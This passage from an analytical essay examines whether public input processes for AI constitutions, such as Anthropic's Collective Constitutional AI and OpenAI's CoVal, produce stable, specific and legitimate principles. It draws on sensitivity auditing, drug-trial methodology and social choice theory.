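| 1. Check for rhetorical use | Does the mathematics clarify the issue, and would something simpler do? |
| 2. Hunt for assumptions | What did the modellers assume, openly or without saying so? |
| 3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Did anyone understate or exaggerate the uncertainty in the inputs? |
| 4. Anticipate criticism | Did the modellers find the sensitive assumptions before their critics did? |
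| 5. Aim for transparency | Can outsiders understand and repeat the analysis? |
| 6. Do the right sums | Does the model address the right problem? |
| 7. Analyse sensitivity thoroughly | Did the modellers vary all the uncertain assumptions together? |

The safety model for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, in the United States, failed several of these tests. It had 286 sub-models. For one crucial input, the speed at which water seeps down from the surface, the modellers used a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Saltelli and colleagues recount that investigators later found a form of chlorine from atmospheric atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, so water must have travelled down at about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, when a model with cracks and faults would have been more realistic. No sensitivity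 analysis within the original range could have revealed the mistake. Saltelli and colleagues use the case to illustrate the sixth rule, but the modellers also failed to examine an important assumption before somebody else exposed it.

Official guidance now includes sensitivity auditing, but only as an option. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) advises on assessing the likely effects of new policies. It says analysts can extend a sensitivity analysis to an audit when the framing needs deeper assessment or when stakeholders strongly disagree about the nature of the problem. It also warns against "quantification at all costs". But it gives auditing only two paragraphs, after several pages on technical methods, and cites the paper by Saltelli and colleagues as further reading without listing the rules. The toolbox doesn't cover AI companies, but its conditions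 for an audit fit public input well, since people disagree about which decisions the public should make.

### What an auditor would find

In Collective Constitutional AI, the moderators removed statements that Anthropic could not train a model to follow. They assumed that the public's views were relevant only if they concerned what a chatbot writes. Huang and colleagues quote one removed statement that wanted AI "restricted from those with a criminal record". It might well have lost the vote, but it concerns who may use the product, which a company can decide in its terms of use. The moderators were also inconsistent, because they let participants vote on whether AI should be an ordained minister, even though training a model to prefer some responses over others cannot make it one.

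This assumption suits a developer, which can invite the public to shape a chatbot's answers without giving up any say over access or release dates. Huang and colleagues warn that their own work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

The filter for familiarity with generative AI was stricter than the main text of their paper suggests. People had to have both read about the subject and discussed it recently, so someone who used ChatGPT every day but hadn't mentioned it to anyone in the past month would have failed.

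The filter was meant to keep out nonsense submissions, which are mainly a problem among people who write statements. To test the assumption that it caused little bias, the organisers could have let people who failed it vote on other participants' statements, then compared their votes with those of people who passed. Under the fourth rule, an auditor would recommend running this test before a critic demanded it.

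Under the first rule, one of Huang and colleagues' conclusions goes beyond their data. They measured polarisation on a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, and they suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But they did not match the sample by political party or break down the votes by demographic group, and Polis's opinion groups are not parties. The low median also depends on which statements people voted on, since few people would object to a friendly AI.

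An auditor would also ask whether the project needed GAC. Lo Piano and colleagues report that a simple formula based on irrigated area closely reproduces the estimates of elaborate global irrigation models. Anyone can use the published votes to check whether a ranking by plain agreement produces nearly the same 95 ideas. If it does, GAC added complexity without protecting any group.

The cut-off of 0.723 looks more precise than it is, because a statement with an average number of votes has a standard error of about 0.05. Huang and colleagues give margins of error for the models' Elo scores but not for GAC. The cut-off is where their list ended, so they don't appear to have hidden anything, but they could have marked the principles near it as uncertain.

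OpenAI's collective alignment study does less well on the sixth rule, because OpenAI staff selected the prompts and participants could not propose other subjects. According to Hitzig and colleagues, the prompts covered 12 principles of the Model Spec, including fairness, empathy and the ban on erotica.

The selection of prompts also affects the finding that participants agreed with the Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. OpenAI found that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If agreement were 60% on prompts about these topics and 85% on all others, overall agreement would be 80% if these topics made up a fifth of the prompts, but about 73% if they made up half. OpenAI looked for prompts on which people might reasonably differ, so its selection may have lowered the figure.

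The more serious problem is that participants judged one conversation at a time, while OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks across all users, such as mass political persuasion. Participants therefore couldn't comment on the risks that could lead reviewers to overrule them. OpenAI could have explained those risks to some participants and asked whether they wanted to change their answers.

Both projects are fairly transparent. Both published their data, and Huang and colleagues also disclosed choices that outsiders would probably never have discovered, such as building a prototype on a rival platform, All Our Ideas, and abandoning it just before launch. The main gap is OpenAI's internal review, since outsiders who can reanalyse the participants' rankings still cannot observe the discussions in which staff decided what to adopt.

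### Changes that matter only in combination

The seventh rule requires a project to vary its choices together, which neither project did. Saltelli and colleagues use a borrowed analogy to explain why varying them one at a time is not enough. If a scaffold is made of several joined stairs, shaking one stair at a time won't show whether the whole structure is safe.

In an invented example, a constitution has room for one more principle, and whichever of two statements has higher agreement gets the place. The organisers have to decide whether to admit people unfamiliar with AI and whether a pass counts as not agreeing. Each group has 100 people, who would vote as follows.

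| Statement | Familiar with AI | Unfamiliar with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI should be creative | 80 agree, 15 disagree, 5 pass | 70 agree, 25 disagree, 5 pass |
| The AI should resist tricks to make it break its rules | 76 agree, 16 disagree, 8 pass | 66 agree, 4 disagree, 30 pass |

The next table shows which statement wins under each combination of choices.

| Who votes | Passes count as not agreeing | Passes left out |
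|---|---|---|
| Familiar people only | Creativity, 80% to 76% | Creativity, 84% to 83% |
| Everyone | Creativity, 75% to 71% | Resisting tricks, 88% to 79% |

Many of the unfamiliar people pass on the second statement, perhaps because they have never heard of such tricks, but hardly any disagree with it. Creativity's lead doesn't change if the organisers include these people but count a pass as not agreeing, and it changes little if they leave out passes but let only familiar people vote. If they include the unfamiliar people and also leave out passes, the second statement wins easily.

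An analyst who changed one thing at a time would try three of the four combinations, find the same winner each time and call the result stable. A sensitivity analysis of the kind used in drug trials would include neither change, because both alter the estimand. Both changes belong in an audit because a developer could make either choice and still describe the result as the public's view.

The European Commission notes that changing one input at a time is common because it takes fewer resources, but that it can be inaccurate. It describes a "global" alternative, in which analysts vary all known uncertain inputs at once over many model runs. Changing several assumptions together can make it hard to tell which one mattered, so this approach may seem to conflict with the FDA's advice. Analysts can avoid the problem with a factorial design, choosing the combinations in advance so that they can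 separate the effects.

With five choices of two settings each, changing one at a time covers only six of the 32 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate how each choice and each pair of choices affects a statement's score, provided that combinations of three or more choices have little additional effect. Many of these runs need no new participants, because a computer can recount passes or regroup voters using existing votes. Organisers can therefore try every combination of those choices. Most of the work goes into testing new menus and new groups of people.

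### An audit without a pass mark

An obvious objection to sensitivity auditing is that its rules are qualitative. Two auditors might disagree about whether Anthropic's filter is a serious flaw or a reasonable precaution, and the rules provide no score to settle the disagreement. Saltelli and colleagues describe the rules as a "minimum, due-diligence requirement" and accept that people who follow them carefully can still make major blunders. Lo Piano and colleagues note that both sides in a dispute can use an audit, one to defend a model and the other to discredit it. They see this as an advantage because each side then has to engage with the other's evidence.

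However, a hostile auditor can always find another assumption to question. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated uncertainty about the effects of smoking. If such criticism kept every public constitution out of training, developers would instead use constitutions written by their own staff, which also depend on untested choices. An auditor should therefore apply the same rules to staff-written constitutions.

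Scoring the assumptions can make disagreements between auditors easier to manage. A Dutch government institute estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110 in the country. Researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind the estimate. At a workshop that included the institute's own experts, participants ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result, and the reviewers then assessed how well the evidence supported each one. The most influential assumptions were the least well supported. The top-ranked assumption, which the ministry had told the institute to make, was that power lines cause leukaemia at all.

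A list like this answers much of the objection, because a numerical threshold needs one. Requiring 90% of principles to reappear means little until somebody specifies which reruns they must reappear in. The economist Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, considered a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the range of results narrow enough to be useful. An audit helps decide how widely to vary the assumptions, and the threshold then limits how much the results may change. For Collective Constitutional AI, the list might begin like this.

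| Assumption | Support for it | Rerun to include |
|---|---|---|
| The filter caused little bias | A survey that asked a looser question | Votes from people who failed the filter |
| The seeds made no material difference | An argument that fits the vote records badly | A different set of seeds |
| Merging kept participants' meaning | Agreement among three members of the team | Merges by an outside team |
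| A pass means not agreeing | The design of the Polis score | Scores that leave out passes |

The developer would then apply its threshold to combinations of these reruns, not only to each one separately.

Rerunning the process cannot usefully test some assumptions. For example, if every run removes the statements that a developer cannot implement through training, the resulting lists could be almost identical and all omit the same views. No equivalence margin would detect the omission. The developer could keep those statements in the vote and publish their results separately for whoever can act on them. Otherwise, it should say that it asked the public only about the chatbot's answers.

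## Informativeness: whether stability rewards vague principles

A list of principles can stay the same in every run because it contains little that anyone could dispute. The 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* include "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", and others that favour the most "acceptable" and the most "worthwhile" response. Almost any group would approve of these, but they hardly help a grader model choose between two responses.

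This suggests an objection to robustness thresholds in general:

1. People who disagree about particular cases can still agree on a vague statement.
2. Vague statements therefore reappear under almost any option set.
3. A developer that requires stability will end up with mostly vague principles.
4. A model trained on vague principles will mainly reflect the views of whoever interprets them, which usually means the grader model and the company that built it.

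If all of this is true, a strict threshold would make public input more stable and less influential at the same time.

### Agreement on vague statements

In 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in a process that used voting and language models to find statements with support on every side. In their paper on the process, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) observe that people usually agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so ranking by agreement may favour bland statements. They didn't measure this effect, and their results fit it only loosely.

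| Statement | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

The demand to end the occupation is concrete and has the least support, but the ceasefire demand is also concrete and has almost as much support as a general condemnation of violence. The table can't show whether vague statements win more support, because it leaves out the statements that failed. The evidence is also limited because the participants were peacebuilders and the language model's instructions warned against vagueness.

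Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, ran an experiment in which 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. The students tried to win the support of 90 people whom an AI system had interviewed, with GPT-4.1 predicting each person's reaction. Some students could hear the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the level of support. Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%, but the students who saw only the level of support wrote lower-quality statements. One student in that group described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement".

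However, most of the gap in quality came from whether the statements acknowledged opposing views. On specificity, the two groups scored 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that some people try vagueness when rewarded for agreement, but no real person voted on the policies, so it does not show that vagueness wins more agreement.

Some designers already take precautions against vagueness. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes opinions on behalf of groups of people, with instructions to take a single clear stance and include a very high level of detail.

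The seed statements in Collective Constitutional AI provide better evidence about what consensus excludes. None of the eight seeds that the organisers labelled potentially controversial reached the constitution, while nine of the other 13 did. However, participants' own statements produced a principle on conspiracy theories similar to one of the eight.

But the controversial seeds were not especially precise. "The AI should act in support of democracy" stayed out, while a principle about contributing to the good of humans, which is about as abstract, got in. Some quite specific principles also got in, such as asking for clarification when a question is unclear and not falling for users who pretend that the rules don't count. Few people have a reason to object to these. Disagreement keeps a statement out, and a statement can avoid disagreement without being vague.

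Parts of Anthropic's own constitution are vague too, even though it never had to win a vote. One principle favours what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. But the constitution also has narrower rules with exceptions, such as a rule against medical advice that still allows general questions about medicine.

### Trade-offs that disappear

Two of the controversial seeds were nearly opposite. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues report that both failed because the opinion groups did not agree on them.

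This was almost bound to happen, because a statement needed about 85% agreement in each group. If nobody agrees with both of two opposed statements, at most one can reach that level, and only if the public is nearly unanimous. Yet the finished constitution has one principle on encouraging the common good and another on respecting human autonomy. Participants approved of both values, but the model received no guidance on which should come first.

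CoVal shows that a list can lose such guidance without becoming vague. For the question about universal basic income, Hitzig and colleagues publish 13 criteria in the full version and four in the condensed one. The four are all fairly concrete: cite evidence from real trials of the policy, set out the pros and cons so that users can decide for themselves, avoid implying that poorer people are lazy, and discuss the effect on work incentives.

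The full list's criteria for a balanced account and a one-sided stance only appear to contradict each other. The average rating of the one-sided criterion was negative, which means that participants wanted the model to avoid that stance. Condensing the list therefore did not remove a view that they favoured on average, but it did remove a positively rated exception that would have let the model abandon neutrality if the evidence was overwhelming.

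Two other examples contain real conflicts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list has positive ratings both for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks and for including Islamic context. For a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, the full list has positive ratings both for a clear moral objection and for a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The condensed lists omit all four criteria. Some of the ratings may come from a single person, because participants who wrote their own criteria were the only ones who saw them. Even so, a developer who checked only for vague wording would miss that the condensed lists leave these conflicts unresolved.

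### What a stability requirement adds

The preference for undisputed statements comes from the consensus rule (GAC, in Anthropic's case), and a stability requirement makes that rule stricter. Stability alone doesn't favour agreement, because a statement that half the public supports in every run has perfectly stable support.

To pass Anthropic's cut-off in 95% of runs, a statement with an average number of votes needs about 89% agreement in each of two groups, rather than 85%. With 1,800 votes, it would need about 87%. By collecting more votes, a developer can therefore avoid much of this extra pressure towards bland principles without lowering its threshold.

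More votes don't help if an idea never comes up under another menu. The statements the organisers merged give some indication of which ideas would return. Even after the moderators removed duplicates, the team grouped 13 statements under reliability and honesty and ten under objectivity. There were three on accessibility for people with disabilities and two on asking for clarification. An idea that several people raise in one run will probably come up in the next, so broad ideas have an advantage, but some specific ones would probably return too. The counts are only a rough guide, because participants could see one another's statements.

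Vague principles are also easier to match when people compare two lists. A coder could match "the most good qualities" with a principle about being worthwhile, acceptable or oriented towards the good, whereas a principle about resisting tricks matches only another one about tricks. A 90% overlap between two constitutions might partly reflect loose matching. Coders could check for this by testing whether the matched principles lead a grader to choose the same responses.

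### How graders fill in the meaning

A vague principle can still change a model's behaviour, but how depends on the grader's interpretation. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined, while the standard model wrote one. Participants may only have meant that a chatbot shouldn't menace people.

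Other principles had equally odd results. The constitution favours learning from mistakes, and the public model told a user it was designed to learn continuously, while the standard model said it could not learn new things over time. When asked about the principle against giving information without high confidence, the public model agreed with it but then argued nearly the opposite, that withholding information because of lower confidence could limit transparency. Despite its firm answer about the moon landing, the public model said it did not judge whether climate change was real, and then reported the scientific consensus.

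These are single answers to prompts the team wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often such answers occur. Newer models might also interpret the principles more sensibly.

By a rough count, about 20 of the 75 principles limit the grader's freedom by naming something a reader could check for in a response, such as racist remarks or the model's failure to identify itself as an AI, though another reader might count 15 or 30. Only a few principles are almost empty. If training used each principle equally often, three empty ones would leave 4% of comparisons to the grader's general taste. Most of the grader's freedom comes from the many principles in between, such as being respectful or fair.

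### The case for leaving principles open

Vague agreements can be useful in law. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on something without agreeing on the theory behind it or on everything that follows from it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he gives the example of people who agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he calls agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions.

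A similar argument supports vague principles in AI training. A developer that waited for the public to agree on every case would never finish. General principles also cover situations nobody foresaw, including new tricks that users invent to get around a specific rule. And people who disagree strongly about politics may be more willing to accept a document that doesn't reject either side's position.

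The main drawback of vague principles is that somebody else has to decide what they mean. Sunstein points out that when legislators require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable", people who were not parties to the agreement define those words. In a legal system, judges often do this, and they hear arguments, publish reasons and can be overruled on appeal. A grader model interprets principles during training, where the public can't see or challenge its decisions. A developer would have a better case for vague principles if it published a sample of those decisions and let people contest them.

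Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, mainly defends agreement on particular outcomes rather than on abstractions. When people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. They might all want to protect an endangered species, some out of duty to nature and others because it could yield medicines. Similarly, participants could agree that a chatbot should refuse to help someone forge documents without agreeing on whether liberty or welfare comes first. This supports asking the public about cases at least as much as it supports vague principles.

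### Assay sensitivity

An ineffective drug can pass a test of similarity. A non-inferiority trial tries to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. If neither drug works in the trial, perhaps because patients forget to take their pills, the two groups will look alike and a useless new drug can pass. Under ICH's E10 guideline of July 2000, which the FDA issued in the United States, such a trial therefore needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

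The guideline also describes an incentive problem. Researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong reason to run a careful trial, because many mistakes hide differences. Researchers who hope to find similarity have less reason to be careful, although noisy measurements can count against them by widening the confidence interval. Public input has the same problem, because two runs would match perfectly if participants clicked "agree" on everything to finish quickly.

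A company can establish assay sensitivity from past trials if those trials regularly distinguished the established drug from a placebo and the new trial closely follows their methods. This is difficult for conditions such as depression, where effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in trials. The company can establish it more directly by including a placebo group in the new trial. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference. AI developers have no long record of similar public-input processes, so they would need something like a placebo.

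The guideline also limits the margin to the smallest effect that the established drug reliably has over a placebo. Suppose a principle changes a grader's choice on only 8% of response pairs, compared with no principle. If the developer treats two principles as equivalent when they lead to different choices on fewer than 10% of pairs, the principle would count as equivalent to no principle at all.

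### A joint test of stability and discrimination

A developer could require each principle to be stable and also to discriminate, meaning that it makes a consistent difference to which responses a grader chooses. The equivalent of a placebo is an instruction with almost no content, such as "Choose the better response." The test could work like this:

1. Collect pairs of responses on subjects the principle covers, including some responses that clearly violate it.
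2. Have a grader choose from each pair twice under the empty instruction, to measure how often it changes its mind by chance.
3. Have it choose again under the principle, and count how many more choices change.
4. Repeat this with a grader from another company, and measure how often the two graders choose the same response under the principle.

An example from CoVal shows why the test needs some bad responses. Hitzig and colleagues scored two versions of GPT-5 on a request for help with using forged documents and bribery to adopt a child from Guatemala. A criterion on recommending experts in Guatemalan adoption law distinguished between the two responses. The more important criterion, against giving step-by-step instructions, did not, because neither version gave any. If it were judged only on these two responses, it would look useless. A response from a model with weaker safeguards could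 show its value, and OpenAI had such a model available, an internal version of GPT-5 that complies with harmful requests more often.

In this invented example, the developer tries ten menus and 200 pairs of responses. A principle passes if it enters the constitution under at least nine menus, changes the grader's choice on a share of pairs at least 10 percentage points above chance, and leads two graders to the same choice at least 70% of the time. Under the empty instruction, the grader's choice changes on 19% of pairs.

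| Principle | Menus that include it | Choices changed | Graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the most good qualities | 10 of 10 | 20% | 75% |
| Name the likely cause of symptoms before recommending a doctor | 5 of 10 | 45% | 88% |
| Be the least scary | 9 of 10 | 40% | 55% |
| Resist tricks to break the rules | 9 of 10 | 42% | 90% |

The principle on good qualities is perfectly stable but has no detectable effect on graders' choices. It changes one percentage point more choices than chance would, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 9, which rules out an effect of 10 points. Graders still agree on 75% of pairs because they have similar general tastes, so agreement alone doesn't show that a principle is informative.

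The medical principle, by contrast, changes choices 26 points more often than chance would, with an interval from about 17 to 35, but half the menus leave it out. The principle on scary responses is stable and has a large effect, but the graders agree only slightly more often than coin tosses would. Only the principle on resisting tricks passes all three parts.

The discrimination test shows only that a principle has content, not that it is important. "Choose the shorter response" would change many choices, and graders would nearly always agree on how to apply it, but it might make the model worse.

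A developer could also cheat by making a principle more specific after the vote. If it rewrote "least scary" as "refuse to write horror stories", graders would agree much more often, but participants never voted for the new wording. Any rewording that changes graders' choices should go back to participants.

### Judging cases instead of principles

Two graders can agree and still both misunderstand what the public meant. To check for this, the developer could show participants the choices that a principle produces. Huang and colleagues suggest that future projects have participants judge a model's behaviour in particular cases, and acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it.

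Suppose that 92% of people agree that an AI should respect human autonomy, but they split 55 to 45 on whether it should help a healthy adult plan a week-long fast. Much of the agreement on the principle would come from its vagueness. Collecting both figures for every principle would directly test whether people who disagree about cases still support vague statements.

The results would still depend on which cases people saw. Suppose the principle on scary responses changes the grader's choice for 60% of requests for horror stories and for no other requests. If one case in 200 is a request for a horror story, the principle changes 0.3% of choices and looks irrelevant, but if one in four is, it changes 15% and looks important. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in CoVal, where the choice of prompts affects which trade-offs are visible.

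Developers could test a principle on both a random sample of real conversations and a set of cases written to challenge it, and report the results separately. The random sample would show how often the principle matters, and the difficult cases would show what happens when it does. Several teams should write the difficult cases independently, because the choice of cases limits what the test can show.

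The grader would still have to interpret if the public judged cases instead of principles. Given a public decision about horror stories, for example, it would have to work out what to do about a crime novel or a frightening medical diagnosis. A developer could give the grader both, by attaching a few cases that the public has judged to each general principle. Where the public was split on a case, the developer could record the split beside the principle instead of letting the grader settle it without anyone seeing.

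## Authority: whether an outcome that changes with the options still binds

A developer whose principles are stable and specific might announce that the public decided them. That announcement implies that the participants settled the outcome and that the developer ought to follow it even where its own staff disagree. Both claims are doubtful if another acceptable set of options would have produced a different outcome. Political theorists have disagreed for decades about how much a similar problem matters in elections.

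### A majority against every option

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose the options are ways for a chatbot to handle a risky medical question: answer in full (A), answer with warnings (B) or refer the user to a doctor (C).

| People | First choice | Second | Third |
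|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

In a majority cycle, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whichever option the organisers choose, most people would rather have one of the others, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

If the organisers hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the order decides everything.

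| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 12–11 | C beats A, 15–8 | C |
| B beats C, 13–10 | A beats B, 12–11 | A |
| C beats A, 15–8 | B beats C, 13–10 | B |

The set of options can also determine the winner. If a generator happens to produce only A and B, A wins. With only B and C, B wins, and with only A and C, C wins.

Some dependence on the menu is unavoidable when people rank options. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule can meet four conditions at once: it produces a consistent collective ranking whatever people's own rankings are, it puts A above B when everybody does, it compares A with B using only people's preferences between those two, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. A rule whose ranking of A and B never changed with the menu would have to meet the third condition, so it would break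 one of the others. A threshold that allowed no change between menus would therefore exclude every reasonable way of combining rankings.

Ratings can escape Arrow's theorem because they record how strongly people feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that rankings alone are not enough for satisfactory collective choices. Polis also avoids cycles, because participants judge each statement separately. But its group-aware consensus (GAC) still depends on which statements are included, because they affect the opinion groups.

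### Riker's argument

The American political scientist William Riker drew a drastic conclusion from results like these in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*. His target was a view he called populism. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* summarises it as the belief that the will of the people ought to be government policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker's argument against it has five steps:

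1. The same preferences can lead to different outcomes under different methods and agendas.
2. No method is uniquely correct, so no outcome is the one true summary of what people want.
3. Organisers can manipulate the agenda, voters can vote strategically, and outsiders usually can't tell whether either has happened.
4. The outcome of a vote therefore does not reveal a popular will.
5. An outcome cannot draw authority from a will that it does not reveal.

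The first premise is well supported. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) retells one of Riker's examples, in which scientists ranked possible sets of trajectories for a pair of spacecraft. Two methods of combining the rankings produced one winner, two others produced a second, and counting only first choices would have produced a third.

The second premise comes from Arrow's theorem. A populist could accept it and still say that the result of any method a community has agreed on counts as the community's will. Dowding's *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006) explains that Riker used the third premise to answer this more modest claim.

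Dowding illustrates manipulation with the example of a university reception that will serve only one drink. Five people from the Business School rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. The organiser uses the Borda count, which gives each drink one point for every drink ranked below it. With six drinks on the list, coffee wins by 40 points to 25. An organiser who wants alcohol then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, which the theologians like even less than beer. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee. The theologians can put coffee back in front by pretending that beer is their least favourite, but only if they notice what the organiser is doing.

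Riker wrote that if voting does not reveal a will, "then the moral imperative evaporates" (quoted in Econlib). Ingham (2013) points out that Riker's argument would hold even if everybody had fully formed, rational opinions, so recruiting better-informed participants would not answer it.

The third premise is weaker for public input than for elections, though. A developer can rerun a public input process with different sets of options, which nobody can do with a national election, and outsiders can recount published votes under other rules. Strategic voting is still hard to detect.

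Riker still supported democracy, but for the more modest reason that voters can remove officials who govern badly. Participants in a public-input process have no such power over a developer. Someone who accepts Riker's argument might therefore care less about a constitution's stability than about whether the public can get rid of it, for example through a regular vote on whether to keep it.

### How often majorities cycle

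In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) replies that damaging cycles and successful manipulation are rare in real politics. Riker and his followers had collected about a dozen historical examples of manipulated agendas. According to Dowding, Mackie examined them all and argued that in each case, either the manipulation had not happened or the evidence for it was very weak. Dowding also notes that Riker sometimes wrongly infers "we can never tell" from "we cannot always tell".

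The figures give Mackie some support. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that Adrian Van Deemen surveyed 265 collective choices and found cycles in about 9% to 10% of them, far fewer than Riker expected. Van Deemen considered the evidence too limited to settle whether cycles matter in practice. A separate study of how Danish towns chose their mayors in 2009 found probable cycles in four of 97 cases.

If a tenth of CoVal's 986 prompts had a cycle, nearly 100 would have no majority winner. The real rate could be quite different, since few of the studies in Van Deemen's survey covered small groups. With so few people per prompt, some cycles would also arise by chance. Anyone with the participants' rankings can count the cycles.

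Even if cycles are rare, a result can depend on which options are offered. Dowding's example has no cycle, because a majority prefers beer to each of the other drinks on both lists. Coffee wins on the short list only because of the Borda count. Averaging people's rankings, as Hitzig and colleagues did for CoVal's follow-up study, always gives the same order as a Borda count. Organisers could instead choose the option that beats each of the others, and report a cycle when no option does. At the reception, this rule would choose beer and leave the theologians with nothing to drink. Dowding would protect people in their position by giving them special rights rather than by changing how votes are counted. A developer could likewise guarantee some things, such as access for disabled users, before asking anyone to vote.

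Mackie's reply also relies on conditions that public input lacks. As Dowding summarises it, the reply rests partly on professional politicians being too canny for an agenda-setter to fool. People on a survey panel have no party leaders to warn them about a slanted set of options. The reply is also a claim about frequency, so a developer who relies on it needs a stability test to measure how often its own results change with the options.

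### Votes as judgements about a right answer

Riker's argument treats votes as expressions of preference. *Democracy and social choice* (Coleman and Ferejohn, 1986) instead treats a vote as a judgement about which answer is correct. Its epistemic defence of voting is that a group may judge better than its members.

The mathematical support comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who also discovered majority cycles. If each of $n$ people (an odd number) independently has a probability $p$ of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority is right with probability

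$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person is right 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 16% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure.

Some questions about chatbots do have correct answers, such as which of two warnings prevents more accidents. Even for those questions, the choice and wording of the options can keep Condorcet's jury theorem from applying. If the options omit the right answer, even a large crowd will choose a wrong one. If the wording nudges everybody in the same direction, their mistakes are no longer independent, as the theorem assumes they are.

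Someone who defends public input on these grounds should therefore want a stability test. If two menus both contain the right answer but produce different results, at least one result is wrong. Matching results don't prove that the answer is right, because a shared bias could produce the same mistake every time. Questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should help an adult take a legal risk, may have no correct answer that everyone could check. Mackie doubts that the epistemic defence can refute Riker even where it is right, and thinks democrats have to dispute the claims about cycles and manipulation directly.

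### Fair procedures and published reasons

A coin toss can settle a dispute even though a second toss might have gone the other way. Proceduralists think people similarly have reason to accept a democratic outcome because the procedure was fair, even if a fair procedure could have produced a different one. An elected mayor has authority even though a different set of candidates might have led to a different winner, partly because other people were free to stand and voters will get another chance.

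One argument in AI ethics takes the same approach. People hold reasonable but conflicting values, so even a developer that had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone. The developer should instead look for a fair way to choose principles, one that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People should also continue to support the principles after seeing them in practice, but changing the options does not test this stability over time.

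A proceduralist will therefore want fair control of the option set and may see no need for a stability test. Stability still matters indirectly, because the more an outcome depends on the option set, the more power its author has. In the majority cycle, whoever picks two of the three options also picks the winner. If every acceptable option set gave the same result, it would hardly matter who wrote it. A developer that cannot arrange fair control could therefore rerun the process with option sets written by independent teams to show that its own control made little difference.

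Patty and Penn, in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), accept the impossibility theorems and see them as a justification for democratic institutions. According to Nou's review, the book's central claim is that somebody has to explain the trade-offs because combining people's preferences often fails to identify a best choice. Patty and Penn argue that at least one choice can always be justified, though not every choice can.

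Suppose a developer states in advance that, if it finds a cycle, it will ignore the narrowest majority. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, the narrowest is the 12–11 vote for A over B. That leaves majorities for B over C and for C over A, so B wins. The developer can justify B by its stated principle, but not A or C.

A different principle could have justified C, which wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24. Patty and Penn acknowledge that their theory does not specify which principles to use. They also take the set of feasible options as given, so the theory cannot show that a menu was fair. A developer that followed the theory would have to publish its principles before seeing the votes, and ideally its reasons for the menu as well. The theory does not require a rerun, but if a rerun with another acceptable menu reversed the result, the developer would have to explain why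 the first menu should prevail.

### Whether the losers accept the result

If fairness gives an outcome authority, it is most important that the losing side recognises that authority. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the losing side's willingness to accept the result as legitimate.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI tools could strengthen it. They recruited 181 crowd workers in the United States to vote on a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. Before voting, about half of them talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of each group also explored an interactive map that showed interviewees' predicted support for each proposal and played clips of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision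 had gone against them.

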